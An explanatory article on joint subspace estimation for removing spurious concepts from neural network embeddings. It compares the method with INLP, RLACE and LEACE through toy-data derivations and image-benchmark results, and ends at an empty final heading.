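# Joint subspace estimation for removing spurious concepts from neural network representations

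## Why does removing a spurious concept also remove useful information?

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) removes an unwanted concept from the internal representation of a trained neural network while keeping the features that the network needs for its task. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because earlier removal methods tend to remove useful features too. The paper's running example is a network that distinguishes cows from penguins in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass and penguins mostly on snow, so the background predicts the animal. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) does nothing to stop the network from relying on the background, so the network may classify a penguin on grass as a cow.

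The animal is the *main-task concept*, the property the model is meant to predict. The background is a *spurious concept*: it goes along with the animal in the training data but does not determine it. Each has a yes-or-no label, y_mt for the main task and y_sp for the spurious concept. Holstege and colleagues write the joint probability as

p(y_mt | x_mt) · p(y_sp | x_sp) · p(x_mt, x_sp),

where x_mt stands for the pixels of the animal and x_sp for the pixels of the background. Each label depends only on its own pixels. The correlation sits entirely in the third factor, because the two sets of pixels tend to occur together, and that factor can change as soon as the photographs come from somewhere else.

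In a classification network of this kind, all the layers before the last turn the input into a list of d numbers, the *embedding* z. The last layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers. Concept removal changes only the embeddings, not the photographs or the trained network. Usually, someone then trains a new linear classifier on the changed embeddings. This takes far less work than editing the concept out of thousands of images.

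Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether concept removal has worked. Suppose the two labels agree in 95 percent of the photographs (a *correlation strength* of 0.95, where 0.5 would mean no correlation). A classifier that uses only the background then scores 95 percent but gets every cow on snow and every penguin on grass wrong. Researchers therefore usually split the data into the four groups formed by the two labels and report the lowest group accuracy, called the *worst-group accuracy*. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst group. With strong regularisation, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

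### Deleting a direction

A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of a few directions in the embedding space. If the spurious concept occupies a known subspace, deleting it is simple linear algebra. Put perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace into the columns of a matrix V, and replace each embedding z by

(I − VVᵀ)z.

The formula subtracts VVᵀz, the part of z that lies inside the subspace. This is an orthogonal *projection*. As *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) explains, it moves each embedding to the closest vector with no component in the deleted subspace.

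In a simple example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for the background (positive for grass) and the second for the animal (positive for cow). A cow on grass might have z = (3, 2) and a cow on snow z = (−3, 2). The background direction is v = (1, 0), so the projection sets the first number to zero and both cows end up at (0, 2). A classifier trained on the result cannot use the first number to tell grass from snow, and the second number is unchanged.

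### Two assumptions about embeddings

The formula assumes that a concept occupies a linear subspace, which is known as the *linear subspace hypothesis*. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this for gender bias in word embeddings by building a non-linear version of an older removal method, and found that a linear subspace captured the bias well. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples to the hypothesis, including language models that represent the days of the week on a circle. They argue that any claim that a representation is linear has to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset. The assumption is less of a problem at the last layer because the final classifier is itself linear, and Holstege and colleagues cite a proof that for a binary task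 it cannot use non-linear information about the spurious concept.

Removing a spurious concept helps only if the network has also learned useful features. If it had learned only grass and snow, deleting the background would leave nothing to classify with. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on composite pictures of land birds and waterbirds whose background matched the bird 95 percent of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on ordinary test pictures and 93.7 percent when the background was plain grey. When the background always matched the bird in training, the figures were 38.4 and 94 percent. The network had therefore learned the bird features, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in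 the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer, on data with groups of equal size, and worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 68.8 to 91.1 percent.

The bird result is weaker evidence than it looks. Izmailov and colleagues also took a network trained only on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and fitted a new last layer without training the rest on the bird pictures. It reached 88.2 percent, so most of the bird features came from earlier training and are weak evidence of what a network learns from correlated data. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a better test without pretraining, on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. At correlations of 95 and 99 percent, a linear classifier could still classify the harder half from the embeddings almost as well as a model trained on that half alone. It failed only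 when the correlation was perfect and the lower picture was much harder (cars and trucks).

It is fairly well established that embeddings contain both spurious and useful features, but much less so that the two lie in cleanly separate directions. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that models learn the useful features more slowly when the spurious feature is simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined medical data and concluded that a retrained last layer remains susceptible to spurious correlations. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Markosyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2023) found the two kinds of feature so entangled in embeddings of bird images that the spurious ones were difficult to remove even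 when they were fully known.

### How the useful features get deleted

Nobody knows the background direction in advance, so the standard approach is to train a linear classifier, often called a *probe*, to predict the spurious label from the embedding, and to delete the direction given by its weights. But cows have horns and stand on grass, so horns predict grass. If the probe gives some weight to horns, its direction tilts toward the horn feature.

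Suppose the probe returns the tilted direction v = (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Projecting out v moves the cow on grass from (3, 2) to (0.12, −0.16) and the cow on snow from (−3, 2) to (−2.04, 2.72). A final classifier that uses the sign of the second number was right about both cows before the projection, but now labels the cow on grass a penguin. Retraining that classifier helps only in part, because all projected embeddings lie on a single line. That leaves one number per photograph, 0.8 times the animal value minus 0.6 times the background value, so the background still affects the result, with its sign reversed.

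A probe trained to detect a spurious concept, such as grass, can also use main-task features, such as horns, even when the spurious features are sufficient. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assumed that the embedding keeps spurious and main-task features in separate coordinates, and that the spurious features alone predict the spurious label perfectly. They then considered a probe that maximises its *margin*, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training examples. If the main-task features also separate those nearest examples by spurious label, putting a little weight on these features increases the margin. Accuracy stays at 100 percent, but the probe's direction tilts toward the main-task features. Logistic regression, the usual choice for a probe, approaches the maximum-margin solution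 on perfectly separable data if it trains long enough.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deletes one probe direction after another. Kumar and colleagues proved that the first deletion either mixes spurious and main-task features or damages the main-task features, and that later deletions cannot undo this. Each further deletion shrinks the embedding, and enough of them can reduce it to zero.

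Their experiments trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all shared one value of the spurious concept, so that the concept was of no use to the classifier, and then removed the concept with INLP. Ideally, this would not change accuracy. In a synthetic task, where the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word and sentence length was the spurious concept, accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance level. It fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On a language inference dataset, accuracy ended at chance for every correlation strength above 0.5, and on two sets of tweets it ended below 60 percent.

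These runs are harsher than normal practice because they continued the removal long after the damage was clear and never retrained the final classifier. But stopping early did not make the method work. In the synthetic task at a correlation strength of 0.8, main-task accuracy began to drop at the 27th iteration. By then, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

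*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed a related weakness. A successful probe shows that an embedding contains information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Holstege and colleagues cite both criticisms as the problem JSE is meant to solve.

### A dataset with known answers

In real embeddings nobody can check which directions truly belong to which concept. Holstege and colleagues therefore built a toy dataset, which the later comparisons of methods also rely on. Each embedding consists of d = 20 numbers that they draw directly from a normal distribution, with no network involved. Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The first two have correlation ρ, and the other eighteen are independent noise. The first coordinate determines the spurious label through a logistic model with slope 3,

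p(y_sp = 1 | z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3z₁)),

and the second determines the main-task label in the same way, with z₂ in place of z₁. The test data have no correlation between z₁ and z₂. The true directions of the two concepts are perpendicular by construction, which suits JSE, because JSE assumes exactly that.

The second coordinate predicts the spurious label, even though the label's formula doesn't include it, because the two coordinates are correlated. For a given z₂, the first coordinate averages ρz₂. At ρ = 0.8, an example with z₂ = 1 has a first coordinate of 0.8 on average, and its spurious label is 1 with probability of about 0.83. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, that probability would be 0.5. Over the whole dataset, guessing the spurious label from the sign of z₂ is right about 74 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for the sign of z₁.

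Once z₁ is known, z₂ adds no information about the spurious label. A logistic probe with unlimited data would therefore put all its weight on z₁, and deleting the probe's direction once would leave z₂ intact. With a couple of thousand examples, the estimated direction is noisy and tilts towards z₂, so deleting it also removes some of z₂. Repeated deletion causes a larger problem. With z₁ gone, the main-task feature z₂ is the best remaining predictor of the spurious label, so a method that keeps deleting until nothing predicts that label will delete z₂ next.

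### Three reasons to remove a concept

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the removal is for.

One purpose of removing a spurious concept is to keep the model working when the correlation changes, as with cows photographed in winter. Worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated test data measures this robustness fairly directly. Leaving some background information in the embedding does little harm if the final classifier gives it little weight, but losing information about the horns is harmful.

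Researchers also remove concepts to find out what a model uses. In amnesic probing, they delete a concept, leave the rest of the model frozen and check whether its performance drops. Any side effect of the removal makes this test misleading. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers did not use the spurious concept but still lost accuracy when it was removed, so an analyst would have wrongly concluded that they depended on it. Incomplete removal can cause the opposite error, where an analyst may conclude that a model does not use a concept when it does. Retraining the final classifier does not help, because the aim is to learn what the original model uses.

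The remaining purpose of concept removal is to hide a sensitive attribute. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) gives the example of software that screens job applications and should not have access to an applicant's gender. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender can also make it harder to predict profession. The usual standard for removal is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can predict the removed concept from the changed embeddings better than a constant guess.

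Hiding an attribute and staying robust are conflicting goals. In the toy data, deleting z₁ and keeping z₂ is ideal for robustness, but the spurious label can still be guessed correctly 74 percent of the time at ρ = 0.8. That would be a serious leak if the label were gender. Linear guardedness requires deleting whatever part of z₂ correlates with z₁, even if it is useful. JSE keeps z₂, and Holstege and colleagues count it among the methods that give up linear guardedness to retain more information about the task.

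## How does joint subspace estimation find the two subspaces?

JSE trains two probes at the same time, one for each label, and requires their directions to be perpendicular. Each probe is a logistic regression. For an embedding z, the spurious probe outputs the probability

ŷ_sp = σ(w_spᵀz + b_sp), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and the main-task probe outputs ŷ_mt in the same way, from its own weights w_mt and intercept b_mt. The loss on one example is the binary cross-entropy (BCE), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A confident wrong answer therefore costs a lot. Holstege and colleagues minimise the sum of both losses over all examples,

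Σᵢ [ BCE(ŷ_sp,i, y_sp,i) + BCE(ŷ_mt,i, y_mt,i) ], subject to w_spᵀw_mt = 0.

Dividing each weight vector by its length gives a spurious direction v_sp and a main-task direction v_mt.

Without the constraint, the sum would split into two separate problems and give two ordinary probes. In the cow example, the tilted probe (0.8, 0.6) put some weight on the animal feature. If joint estimation kept that direction, the main-task direction would have to be perpendicular to it, which in two dimensions means (−0.6, 0.8), and grass would count as evidence against a cow. The cow on grass at (3, 2) would score −1.8 + 1.6 = −0.2 and be classified as a penguin. Most cows in the training data stand on grass, so this mistake would raise the loss considerably, and the minimisation turns both directions back towards (1, 0) and (0, 1). The constraint thus prevents the two directions from tilting towards each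 other, as separate probes tend to do on correlated data.

To enforce the constraint, Holstege and colleagues run ordinary stochastic gradient descent but use only the part of w_mt that is perpendicular to w_sp:

ŷ_mt = σ(zᵀ(I − P)w_mt + b_mt), with P = w_sp w_spᵀ / (w_spᵀw_sp).

For example, if w_sp = (2, 0) and w_mt = (1, 3), the main-task probe uses (0, 3). The main-task direction is (I − P)w_mt divided by its length, and is perpendicular to w_sp whatever values w_mt takes during training. Errors on the main task also change w_sp, because w_sp appears in both losses, which have equal weight. The formula therefore need not favour the spurious label, even though it removes a component only from the main-task weights.

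### The two loops

In a real network a concept usually takes up several directions, and then one perpendicular pair is not enough. The spurious direction could still contain some of the horn feature, as long as the main-task direction relied on something else, such as the shape of the body. JSE therefore repeats the joint fit inside two nested loops:

1. Make a working copy of the embeddings, without any spurious directions accepted so far. Fit the pair of probes. If v_mt passes the tests for a main-task direction, project it out of the working copy and fit again. Continue until v_mt fails.
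2. Take v_sp from the last of these fits. If it passes the tests for a spurious direction, add it to the list, discard the working copy and return to step 1.
3. If v_sp fails, stop. The accepted directions form the matrix V in the projection (I − VVᵀ)z.

JSE temporarily deletes the accepted main-task directions before choosing a spurious one, so that the spurious direction cannot contain any of them. It restores the main-task features before the next round.

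On the toy data, where the first coordinate determines the spurious label and the second the main-task label, the procedure should take four fits. At ρ = 0.8 it goes like this:

- The first fit returns roughly z₁ as the spurious direction and z₂ as the main-task direction. Since z₂ predicts the main-task label better than the spurious one, it passes as a main-task direction and leaves the working copy.
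- In the second fit, z₁ is the only useful coordinate left. It predicts both labels but the spurious one better, so the joint loss is lowest when z₁ goes to the spurious probe and the main-task probe gets noise. The noise direction fails, which ends the inner loop, and JSE accepts z₁ as spurious.
- The third fit starts with z₁ gone and z₂ restored. Again z₂ passes as a main-task direction.
- The fourth fit has only noise to work with. Both directions fail and the search ends, with z₁ as the only deleted direction.

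Holstege and colleagues found that, on a sample of 2,000 examples, JSE identified a single spurious vector, and the remaining separation between the classes belonged to the main task. INLP, by contrast, would delete z₂ after removing z₁.

Holstege and colleagues say the method needs at most d_mt × d_sp fits, where d_mt and d_sp are the dimensions of the main-task and spurious subspaces. This omits the failed fit at the end of each loop. Including those fits brings the count closer to (d_mt + 1)(d_sp + 1), which gives the four fits above. Each fit is only a pair of logistic regressions, so the method takes little computation by either count.

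### Testing a direction

The loops depend on deciding whether a direction is a "proper" spurious or main-task direction. A spurious direction has to meet two criteria:

- It predicts the spurious label better than a classifier that ignores the embedding and always makes the majority guess.
- It predicts the spurious label better than it predicts the main-task label.

For a main-task direction, the labels swap roles. INLP already uses the first criterion, but the second is new. If a fit to the toy data returned z₂ as a spurious direction, JSE would reject it under the second criterion, because z₂ predicts the main-task label better than the spurious-concept label.

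To apply the criteria, JSE reduces each embedding to a single number, vᵀz, and fits a small logistic regression on that number for each label. For every example it then computes a difference d between two losses. In the first test, d is the loss for the direction's own label minus the loss of the majority guess. In the second, d is the loss for the spurious label minus the loss for the main-task label. Holstege and colleagues average d within each of the four label groups and then take the plain mean of the four averages, d̄ = (d̄₁ + d̄₂ + d̄₃ + d̄₄)/4. The test statistic is

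t = (d̄ − Δ) / √( (1/16) Σ_g s_g²/n_g ),

where s_g² is the variance of d in group g, n_g is the number of examples in that group, and Δ is an offset that is zero in the first test and by default also in the second. With a large sample, t follows a standard normal distribution if the true mean difference equals Δ. At the 5 percent level that the experiments used, a spurious direction passes if t is below −1.645 in both tests. A main-task direction also needs t below −1.645 in the first test, but above 1.645 in the second. The tests generally use validation data, because a direction can look better than it is on the examples that produced it.

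The formula printed in the paper has no square root, so it divides by the variance instead of the standard error. This must be a mistake, because the paper's derivation gives a standard normal limit only after division by the standard error. A mean difference of −0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 gives t = −0.5, which is no evidence of a real difference. Without the square root, the same values give −25, so an implementation of the printed formula would accept almost any direction with a slightly negative difference.

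A direction that predicts both labels about equally well fails the second test, whether it is the spurious or the main-task candidate. If it is the spurious candidate, JSE stops and leaves it in the embedding. So when JSE cannot separate the two concepts, it removes too little, whereas INLP would remove too much. This is a sensible default for robustness, but it works poorly for hiding a sensitive attribute.

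#### Why the four groups have equal weight

Suppose the background matches the bird in 90 percent of the photographs, and a direction predicts the background perfectly. Its loss for the background, the spurious label, is close to zero. A probe can also use this direction to predict the bird well, by giving the matching bird a probability of 0.9. The loss is then 0.11 when the two match and 2.30 when they do not, which averages 0.33 over all the photographs. If the matching and non-matching groups have equal weight, the average is 1.20, so the gap between the losses for the two labels is almost four times as wide and much easier to detect. Holstege and colleagues compared the two averages on Waterbirds, the composite bird pictures described earlier. When the correlation was strong, the simple average gave lower overall and worst-group accuracy than the weighted one.

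#### What the offset corrects

The second test compares losses for two different labels, so it is fair only if the labels are about equally hard to predict. Holstege and colleagues changed the slopes in the toy data from 3 for both labels to 6 for the spurious label and 2 for the main-task label, making the spurious label much easier to predict. At ρ = 0.9, the sign of z₂ then matches the spurious label about 83 percent of the time and the main-task label only about 78 percent, so the true main-task direction looks spurious. With Δ = 0, both overall and worst-group accuracy fell at this correlation.

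To fix this, Holstege and colleagues estimate the difference in difficulty from the first joint fit. They take the loss of v_sp on the spurious label, subtract the loss of v_mt on the main-task label, average over the four groups of the validation set, and use the result as Δ. In this experiment Δ is negative, which makes it harder for a direction to count as spurious and easier for it to count as main-task. With this adjustment the drop disappeared. The heuristic relies on the first pair of directions being roughly right before they have been tested. In their other experiments they kept Δ at zero, though in practice one label is often easier than the other.

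### Do the subspaces have to be perpendicular?

JSE assumes that every spurious direction is perpendicular to every main-task direction. The features can still be statistically dependent. In the toy data, the two directions are perpendicular, but the coordinates along them have a correlation of up to 0.9.

Holstege and colleagues defend the assumption that the two subspaces are orthogonal by arguing that different features determine the two labels. They also cite the last-layer retraining results of Kirichenko and colleagues as evidence that networks represent high-level concepts distinctly. Neither argument shows that the features are orthogonal. Multiplying all embeddings by an invertible matrix can change the angles between features, yet the network will make exactly the same predictions if the last layer is adjusted to compensate. Distinct features can therefore meet at almost any angle,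 and nothing in ordinary training forces that angle to be 90 degrees.

They also offer a second reading, which is easier to accept. The true subspaces may overlap, and JSE looks for one part of each that still predicts its label well, with the two parts perpendicular to each other. With hundreds of dimensions, there should be enough room to find such parts. Under this reading, JSE requires its estimated subspaces to be perpendicular without assuming that the network's true subspaces are. Holstege and colleagues leave tests of that assumption to future work. If the true subspaces do overlap, JSE may leave some of the spurious subspace in place or delete some of the main-task subspace, with no guarantee about how much.

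They did check one case in which it fails. They turned the main-task direction in the toy data so that it made an angle of 75 degrees with the spurious one, which gives

p(y_mt = 1 | z) = σ(0.63z₁ + 2.37z₂).

JSE returned two perpendicular directions slightly away from the true ones, so it deleted a little of the main-task direction and left a little of the spurious one. Its accuracy was slightly worse than when the true directions were perpendicular, but better than the accuracy of INLP, RLACE and LEACE, which lost main-task information even at ρ = 0.

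This is a mild test because at 75 degrees only about 7 percent of the squared length of the main-task direction lies along the spurious direction, compared with half at 45 degrees. In this example, z₁ also helps determine the main-task label, so it is no longer purely spurious. Deleting it must therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, however well a method estimates the directions.

### Small samples and strong correlation

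When two features nearly always occur together, few examples show which of them goes with which label. An ordinary logistic probe on the toy data wrongly gives some weight to the other concept's coordinate, and the variance of that weight is proportional to 1 / (n(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of training examples. At ρ = 0.9 the probe needs about five times as many examples as at ρ = 0 to be equally precise. Fitting two probes under a common constraint reduces this variance but does not remove it.

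Holstege and colleagues ran JSE on toy datasets of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, and it lost accuracy when the sample was small and the correlation high. They attribute this to pairs of perpendicular directions that fit the training data well but don't match the true ones. INLP got worse with more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that z₂ predicts the spurious label, and INLP then deletes z₂. In the main toy experiment, JSE lost little accuracy between ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9. Its average accuracy fell from 83.7 to 82.9 percent and its worst-group accuracy from 82.0 to 80.3 percent.

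The problem is more visible on real images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 87.77 percent at a correlation strength of 0.9 to 83.30 percent at 0.95, and Holstege and colleagues suspect the same noise is the cause. This is plausible because at 0.95 only about 60 of the 1,199 validation pictures showed a bird on the "wrong" background, and those 60 carried half the weight in every test. Equal weighting makes the gap between the labels easier to see, but it also makes the tests depend heavily on the smallest groups.

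### Variants

The algorithm treats the two concepts differently, since it looks for main-task directions in the inner loop and spurious ones in the outer loop. Holstege and colleagues tried swapping the loops. They also tried keeping only the main-task subspace, with the projection V_mtV_mtᵀz, where the columns of V_mt are the main-task directions. This deletes everything that JSE has not identified as relevant to the task, whether it is spurious or not. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent and averaged over five runs, was as follows:

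| Correlation strength | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard JSE | 87.57 | 88.60 | 87.96 | 88.76 | 87.77 |
| Loops swapped | 87.83 | 87.16 | 88.34 | 88.75 | 87.11 |
| Only the main-task subspace kept | 88.43 | 88.47 | 88.61 | 88.01 | 86.86 |

The standard version is ahead at 0.9, but by less than one percentage point, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.3 points. No version leads at every strength, so these results give little reason to prefer one. The last row implies that the main-task directions found by the inner loop contain nearly all the information that the bird classifier needs. Holstege and colleagues suggest keeping only the main-task subspace when it has far fewer dimensions than the spurious one, because a classifier with fewer inputs is less sensitive to noise.

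In the image experiments, principal component analysis first reduced the embeddings from 2,048 to 300 numbers by keeping the directions of greatest variance. On Waterbirds, skipping this step increased computation but made little or no difference to accuracy.

### What data the method needs

JSE needs examples with both labels, so someone has to know what the spurious concept is and annotate it. The annotated sample can be smaller than the training set. In one experiment, Holstege and colleagues estimated the spurious subspace using background labels for only 500, 1,000 or 1,500 pictures, then removed it from all the embeddings and trained the final classifier on the full dataset. JSE does not need data without the correlation. They chose the learning rate and weight decay on a validation set that had the same correlation as the training set.

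All four groups must contain some examples. If every cow stood on grass and every penguin on snow, the two labels would be identical and no test could separate them. The test statistic also requires at least two examples per group to compute a variance, and many more for the normal approximation to be accurate.

Both concepts have to be binary. To remove several spurious concepts, one can run JSE once for each and project out all the subspaces together. Holstege and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the main task and sex and glasses as the spurious concepts. Across the four groups defined by hair colour and sex, worst-group accuracy was 67.8 percent with ordinary training, 80.0 after removing sex alone and 78.7 after removing both. Across the groups defined by hair colour and glasses, it was 64.0 percent with ordinary training, 74.2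 after removing glasses alone and 69.0 after removing both. Removing an additional concept seems to lower accuracy somewhat, although the glasses figures are very uncertain because the test set contained only 30 blond people with glasses.

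## How does it differ from INLP, RLACE and LEACE?

INLP, RLACE, LEACE and JSE all use a linear map to delete directions from the embeddings, and a new linear classifier then learns the main task from what is left. They differ mainly in which directions they delete. In their 2025 follow-up to JSE, Holstege and colleagues proved that two projections that delete the same directions (have the same kernel) lead to identical predictions if the new classifier trains without a penalty on large weights (regularisation).

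Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. Qz differs from z only by a vector in that kernel, which P maps to zero, so PQz = Pz. Pz is therefore a linear function of Qz, and vice versa. A linear classifier can absorb that function into its weights, so it can learn exactly the same rules from Pz or Qz.

The kernels are easy to compare on the toy data, where only two coordinates matter. z₁ determines the spurious label, and z₂ determines the main-task label. Their correlation is ρ in the training data and zero in the test data.

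### INLP: deleting until nothing predicts the label

INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted label, removes the direction of its weights from the embeddings, and trains another classifier on what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that one removal is rarely enough because several directions can each predict part of the label. INLP therefore repeats the process until no classifier does better than chance, then multiplies the projections together to get the final map. Each orthogonal projection changes the distances between embeddings less than any other projection that removes only the classifier's direction, but repeating the removal damages the embeddings.

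On the toy data at ρ = 0.8, INLP deletes z₁ and then z₂, which leaves nothing for the main task. In a sample of 2,000 examples, Holstege and colleagues found that the deleted directions were mixtures of z₁ and z₂, but the outcome is the same because deleting any two different mixtures removes both coordinates.

A rough calculation shows why a larger sample makes this worse. At ρ = 0.1, the sign of z₂ matches the spurious label about 52.8 percent of the time. With 500 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent is 2.2 percentage points, so an advantage of 2.8 points can easily be mistaken for chance, and INLP may not remove z₂. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 points, and INLP will almost certainly detect the advantage.

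INLP's average accuracy on the toy test data fell from 83.7 percent at ρ = 0 to 73.9 percent at ρ = 0.3 and 55.9 percent at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.3, its accuracy varied about twelve times as much between runs as JSE's, which suggests that INLP kept most of z₂ in some runs and deleted it in others.

### RLACE: deleting against an opponent

Adversarial removal, an older approach, trains two models against each other. One model, the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted concept from the embedding, while the other learns to change the embedding so that the prediction fails. But the prediction can also fail because the adversary is weak, and a new classifier may then still detect the concept. Holstege and colleagues included a version with a single linear adversary in their comparisons and concluded that the spurious features were still present after training.

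RLACE keeps the adversary but allows only one kind of change, an orthogonal projection that deletes a chosen number of directions k. It solves

max over P, min over w and b, of Σᵢ BCE(σ(wᵀPzᵢ + b), y_sp,i).

The adversary chooses the weights w and intercept b to predict the spurious label as well as possible, and RLACE chooses the projection P to make that best prediction as bad as possible. Gradient methods cannot search the set of projections directly, because the average of two different projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore relaxes the constraint during training, letting P be any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 that add up to d − k, and replaces P with the nearest projection at the end.

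INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the label, while RLACE looks for the direction whose deletion most reduces how well the label can be predicted. These directions differ on the toy data. The best predictor is z₁, but deleting it leaves z₂, which still predicts the spurious label. A single deletion prevents prediction only if the remaining coordinate is uncorrelated with z₁ in the training data. The only such combination of z₁ and z₂ is z₂ − ρz₁, whose covariance with z₁ is ρ − ρ = 0, so RLACE has to delete the direction (1, ρ).

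### LEACE: a formula with a guarantee

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE in 2023. It needs no adversary and no loop. Let c be the vector of covariances between each number in the embedding and the unwanted label, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings and m their mean. For a binary label, LEACE replaces z with

z − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

Up to scale, cᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) is a linear regression's prediction of the label. LEACE subtracts c from the embedding in proportion to that prediction. Afterwards, the covariance between the embedding and the label is exactly zero. Of all the linear maps (with an added constant) that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

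Zero covariance is enough for linear guardedness. With a binary label, zero covariance means that both classes have the same average embedding, so any linear score wᵀz + b has the same average in both classes. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so the average loss in each class is at least as high as the loss at the average score. A constant guess can therefore achieve a loss at least as low as that of any linear classifier. However, a linear classifier can still sometimes beat the majority guess on accuracy if the two classes have distributions of different shapes.

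Several simpler methods delete the same direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced Mean Projection, which orthogonally projects out the difference between the two class means, a multiple of c. In experiments on gender in word embeddings, one projection hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well as 35 steps of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of other words less. INLP scored better on a standard test of biased word associations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) recommends Mean Projection and LEACE over INLP for finding out what a model uses, because INLP also makes random changes to the embeddings.

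RLACE and LEACE avoid INLP's excess deletions but, like INLP, they don't use the main-task label to determine what to delete. They therefore don't solve the problem that JSE addresses.

### What LEACE does to the toy data

Holstege and colleagues report LEACE's accuracy on the toy data without deriving it, but it follows from the formula. The spurious label depends only on z₁, and z₂ is related to it only through the correlation ρ, so c is a multiple of (1, ρ). The regression prediction is a multiple of z₁. LEACE therefore turns (z₁, z₂) into

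(0, z₂ − ρz₁)

and leaves the eighteen noise coordinates as they were. This looks as if LEACE had simply deleted z₁, but the second number now contains z₁ with a negative sign. At ρ = 0.8, the examples (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have the same main-task feature, yet they become (0, 0.2) and (0, 1.8).

A retrained classifier has to use the sign of z₂ − 0.8z₁. Suppose first that the labels have no noise, so each label is the sign of its coordinate. When the two labels differ, z₁ and z₂ have opposite signs, so z₂ − 0.8z₁ has the same sign as z₂ and the classifier is always right. When the labels agree, it is right only if |z₂| > 0.8|z₁|. For uncorrelated normal coordinates, the probability of this is 1 − arctan(0.8)/90°, or 57 percent.

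The actual toy labels are noisy, which lowers both figures. Approximating the logistic curve with a normal one gives 55.5 percent where the labels agree and 92.1 percent where they differ. Holstege and colleagues measured 55.6 and 91.9 percent, averaged over the two groups in each case. The close match shows that LEACE's removal of main-task features, which they call inadvertent, follows from the guarantee itself, so more data or better estimation would not prevent it.

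The table compares the methods at ρ = 0.8. Its second column shows what would remain of the two coordinates if each method estimated its directions perfectly. The other columns give test accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 runs.

| Method | What remains | Labels agree | Labels differ | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSE | z₂ | 83.5 | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| ERM (no removal) | z₁ and z₂ | 86.0 | 77.8 | 76.0 |
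| RLACE | z₂ − ρz₁ | 57.6 | 91.4 | 55.9 |
| LEACE | z₂ − ρz₁ | 55.6 | 91.9 | 54.0 |
| INLP | neither | 54.9 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The worst-group figures are lower than the others because Holstege and colleagues took the lowest group in each run before averaging. Because the labels are noisy, even a perfect classifier would reach only about 84 percent accuracy, so JSE loses very little accuracy. RLACE and LEACE give almost the same results, as expected from the theorem about kernels.

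All three older methods do worse than no removal at all. However, the toy data favor ERM because z₁ adds no information about the main-task label once z₂ is known. With unlimited data, an ordinary classifier would therefore ignore z₁. This makes the experiment a better test of whether removal does harm than of whether a network needs it.

### Can the features still be recovered?

In a more direct test, Holstege and colleagues tried to reconstruct z₁ and z₂ from the changed embeddings with linear regression. They used data in which the two were uncorrelated, so neither could stand in for the other. A good method should let the regression recover z₂ but not z₁. JSE preserved z₂, while the other methods removed at least part of it. JSE, INLP and RLACE removed z₁ to a similar extent, but LEACE left some of it.

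The LEACE result follows from the same formula. At ρ = 0.8, a regression on z₂ − 0.8z₁ recovers 61 percent of the variance of z₂ and 39 percent of the variance of z₁. The RLACE result is harder to explain. RLACE's accuracy was 34 percentage points higher where the labels differed than where they agreed, which is possible only if the classifier could still use z₁. The reconstruction test should then have recovered a good deal of z₁ from RLACE's embeddings too.

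LEACE can hide the spurious label and still leave z₁ in the embedding because its guarantee holds only for data with the same covariances as the training data. In the training data, the −0.8z₁ in the remaining coordinate exactly cancels the part of z₂ that is linearly predictable from z₁. In the uncorrelated test data, z₂ has no such part, so the −0.8z₁ is not cancelled. With noise-free labels, the remaining coordinate would then predict the spurious label correctly 71 percent of the time.

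### What JSE gives up

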